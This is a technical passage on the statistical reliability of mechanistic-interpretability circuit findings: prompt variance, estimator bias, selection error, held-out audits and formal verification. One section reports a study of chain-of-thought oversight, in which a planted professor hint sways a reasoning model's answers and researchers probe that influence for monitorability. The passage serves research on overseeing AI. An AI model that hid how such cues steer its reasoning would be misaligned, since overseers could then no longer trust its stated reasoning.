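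The population of prompts matters just as much. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored the connections of GPT-2 small separately on each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which followed several templates. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. In one case, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another.

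An average over templates can hide rankings that differ between templates. Suppose h1 scores 0.8 on one template and 0 on another, while h2 scores 0.5 on both. On an equal mix of the two, h2 leads by 0.5 to 0.4, and a confidence bound will certify that order given enough prompts. But h1 leads by 0.3 on the first template, and averaging over more prompts from the same mix cannot reveal this. Nor does any confidence bound apply to templates outside the declared population.

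### How much circuit scores vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much connection scores in GPT-2 small vary between prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half its mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients. The gradient estimates had smaller standard deviations than the exact scores, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

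If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the same precision takes 400 prompts. Averaging reduces only the random part of the error, so if a gradient estimate is too low on every prompt, the average will also be too low.

Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit with each resample. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the index was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each share about 72. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8.

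New datasets of the same kind gave 0.790 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. This is compatible with the split between templates, because a circuit averaged over many phrasings can be stable even if single phrasings use different connections. The index gives a borderline connection the same weight as the most important one, so a low value does not show whether the top-ranked connections changed. Méloux and colleagues therefore allow that a fluctuating circuit may contain a stable core.

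Some of the variation comes from the estimator. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along the path between the two inputs by the total change in activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, a score called conductance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\big) \cdot \nabla_a Y(x^k)$$

The points $x^0, \dots, x^K$ are evenly spaced on the path, and $a^k$ is the activation at $x^k$. If the output is a sum of separate branches, exact conductance provably ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, whereas the EAP-IG score may not.

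For example, let the input $x$ move from 0 to 1. One branch has the activation $x^2$ and adds the square of that activation to the output, so its exact effect is 1. Another branch has the activation $x$ and adds 0.8 times that activation, so its exact effect is 0.8. With many small steps, conductance gives 1 and 0.8, while EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses the ranking of the two branches.

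Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

### Picking the best of many

Researchers often scan many sites and report the one with the highest score, which introduces a selection error. Suppose 144 sites all have a true effect of zero and independent, normally distributed measurement errors. The highest score will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it will usually exclude zero, falsely indicating an effect. When the top site does have a real effect, its score still tends to overstate that effect, because a site is more likely to rank first when its measurement error is positive.

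One remedy is a bound that covers every candidate, like the one for all 144 heads. The other is to keep the choice fixed and measure it again on new data.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) shows what this second measurement can reveal. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a note saying that a professor believed a particular wrong answer. To find where the note influences the model, they patched activations from runs without the note into runs with it. They scored the patching by the share of the right answer's lead that it restored.

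The scan covered six layers and 24 token positions, using 33 questions on which the note had changed the answer and 33 matched controls. Some sites restored more of the lead on the changed questions than on the controls. However, patching the most promising sites together restored less of the lead on the changed questions than on the controls. The same happened when the researchers chose sites using some of the questions and tested them on the rest.

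The negative results are also limited, because the score's denominator is a gap between runs that varies by question and can change sign, and because the score is cut off at 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the mechanism is weaker on the changed questions, or that no compact site exists. The scan alone would have suggested a location that the later tests did not support.

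Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, turns this kind of check into a fixed procedure that selects a site on one set of problems, freezes the choice, and then audits it on another set. If the selection is allowed a 5% chance of error and the audit 15%, the total chance of a wrong label is at most 20%. To estimate the difference between two success rates to within $\Delta$ with a failure probability of $\alpha$, $2\ln(2/\alpha)/\Delta^2$ problems are enough, which is 738 for $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$.

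The experiments used arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B solved but got wrong when the prompt included misleading text, such as a riddle or worked examples with wrong answers. Each patch replaced the activation of one layer at the first generated token with its value from the successful run. Tai split 30 problems in half 5,000 times, each time choosing the layers that restored at least 30% of the answers in one half and testing them on the other.

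In three combinations of model and misleading text, the chosen layers restored 18 to 45 percentage points more answers than the remaining layers did. But the same layer ranked best in both halves of only 49%, 33% and 0% of the splits. The data therefore supported a range of layers but did not reliably identify the best one.

The audit on 100 new problems also raised doubt about whether patches restored answers by transferring information about the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B with the riddle, activations from the successful run restored 40% of the answers, random vectors restored 42%, and vectors of zeros restored 20%. In Llama3-8B with the wrong examples, the real activations restored 70% and random vectors restored 52%. A patch can therefore restore an answer by disrupting the misleading signal, even if the inserted activation contains nothing specific to the problem. A certificate for the success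 rate alone would not show whether a patch worked this way or by supplying information about the problem.

### Proofs that cover a whole region

An average recovery of 0.97 is compatible with complete failure on 3% of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the average with a statement about every patch from a continuous region. Let $C$ be a circuit, $\bar C$ the rest of the network, and $Z$ a region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most a small amount. The circuit is patching-robust on a reference input $x$, with tolerance $\tau$, if

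$$\lVert Y(x;\, \bar C \leftarrow z) - Y(x) \rVert \le \tau \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

where $Y$ now stands for all the network's outputs. With several reference inputs, the condition must hold for each one. Ordinary patching checks it for a handful of inputs $z$, but the region contains infinitely many.

To prove the condition, the researchers link two copies of the original network into a larger one. One copy processes $z$ and supplies the activations outside the circuit. The other runs the circuit on $x$ with those activations inserted. A neural network verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, then checks whether the result can differ from $Y(x)$ by more than $\tau$.

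Suppose, for example, that the only component outside the circuit is a neuron that outputs $h = \max(0, z)$, where $z$ can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Then $h$ must lie between 0 and 0.5. If the patched output is $3 + 0.4h$, it lies between 3 and 3.2. If the original output is 3.1, no patch from the region can change it by more than 0.1. In deeper networks, the calculated limits can be wider than the true range, so the verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement.

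The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component after another, keeping a removal only if the proof still succeeds. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on small image classifiers. They compared the results with circuits from the same search using zero ablation instead of a proof:

| Images | Average size of verified circuit | Average time | Zero-ablation circuits that are robust |
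|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 65.6 filters | 90 minutes | 46.4% |
| MNIST (digits) | 17.0 neurons | 12 minutes | 58.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 34.3 filters | 48 minutes | 38.0% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.4 filters | 3 minutes | 57.1% |

The ordinary search took less than a second on average. The verified circuits took longer to find but were about the same size as the ordinary ones. About half of the ordinary circuits failed somewhere in the region, even though they had passed the test used to find them.

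These networks are far smaller than a language model, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models. Choosing a region is also harder for language because a small change to a prompt's token vectors, unlike a small change to an image, usually produces something that corresponds to no text. The certificate covers a circuit as a whole and does not rank its components. In principle, the same construction could compare two patched runs and prove that one component outscores another throughout a region, which would certify an entry's place in a map.

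### Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness

In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate three statements that are easily confused when someone calls a set of components "the mechanism" for a behaviour. The set is sufficient if intervening on it is enough to produce the behaviour, necessary if the behaviour would have failed without it, and unique if no other set would do. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

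They treat necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input. This is well defined only once the researcher specifies what stays fixed. Networks are easier to study than patients because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one component changed. The result still depends on the replacement value and on whether later components are allowed to change in response. Joshi and colleagues recommend combining noising with denoising as a practical step, but using both still does not rule out alternative pathways.

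| Certificate | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Lower bound on the average denoising score | The component restores that much of the behaviour on average, in the declared population |
| Lower bound on the average noising score | The intact network loses that much of the behaviour on average without the component's original value |
| Patching-robust circuit | The circuit is sufficient on the reference inputs, for every patch from the region |

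None of the three supports the claim that a circuit is unique. In the IOI experiment, the circuit of three name movers and the circuit of 13 heads both met the 0.95 threshold, so the certificate for the 13 heads does not show that the other ten are necessary.

Testing components one at a time can also make a component seem necessary when it isn't. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals $x_2$. It combines its components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component $v_1$ equals $x_2$, both $v_2$ and $v_3$ equal $x_1$, and $v_4$ equals $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. The circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ gives the right output, and removing any one of them breaks it. Yet removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which works alone. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ also works without $v_1$.

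Stronger conclusions are possible if adding components to a valid circuit can never make it invalid. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when the circuit must match the network for all inputs in one region and all patches from a region that contains it, provided that any mix of activations reachable in the patching region is itself reachable there. Under these conditions, if the full network fails the test when a single component is left out, every valid circuit must contain that component. If this is true of every component in a valid circuit, that circuit is part of every other valid circuit and is the unique smallest one. Establishing this requires a counterexample for each component, since a verifier's failure to find a proof is not evidence that the network fails the test without that component.
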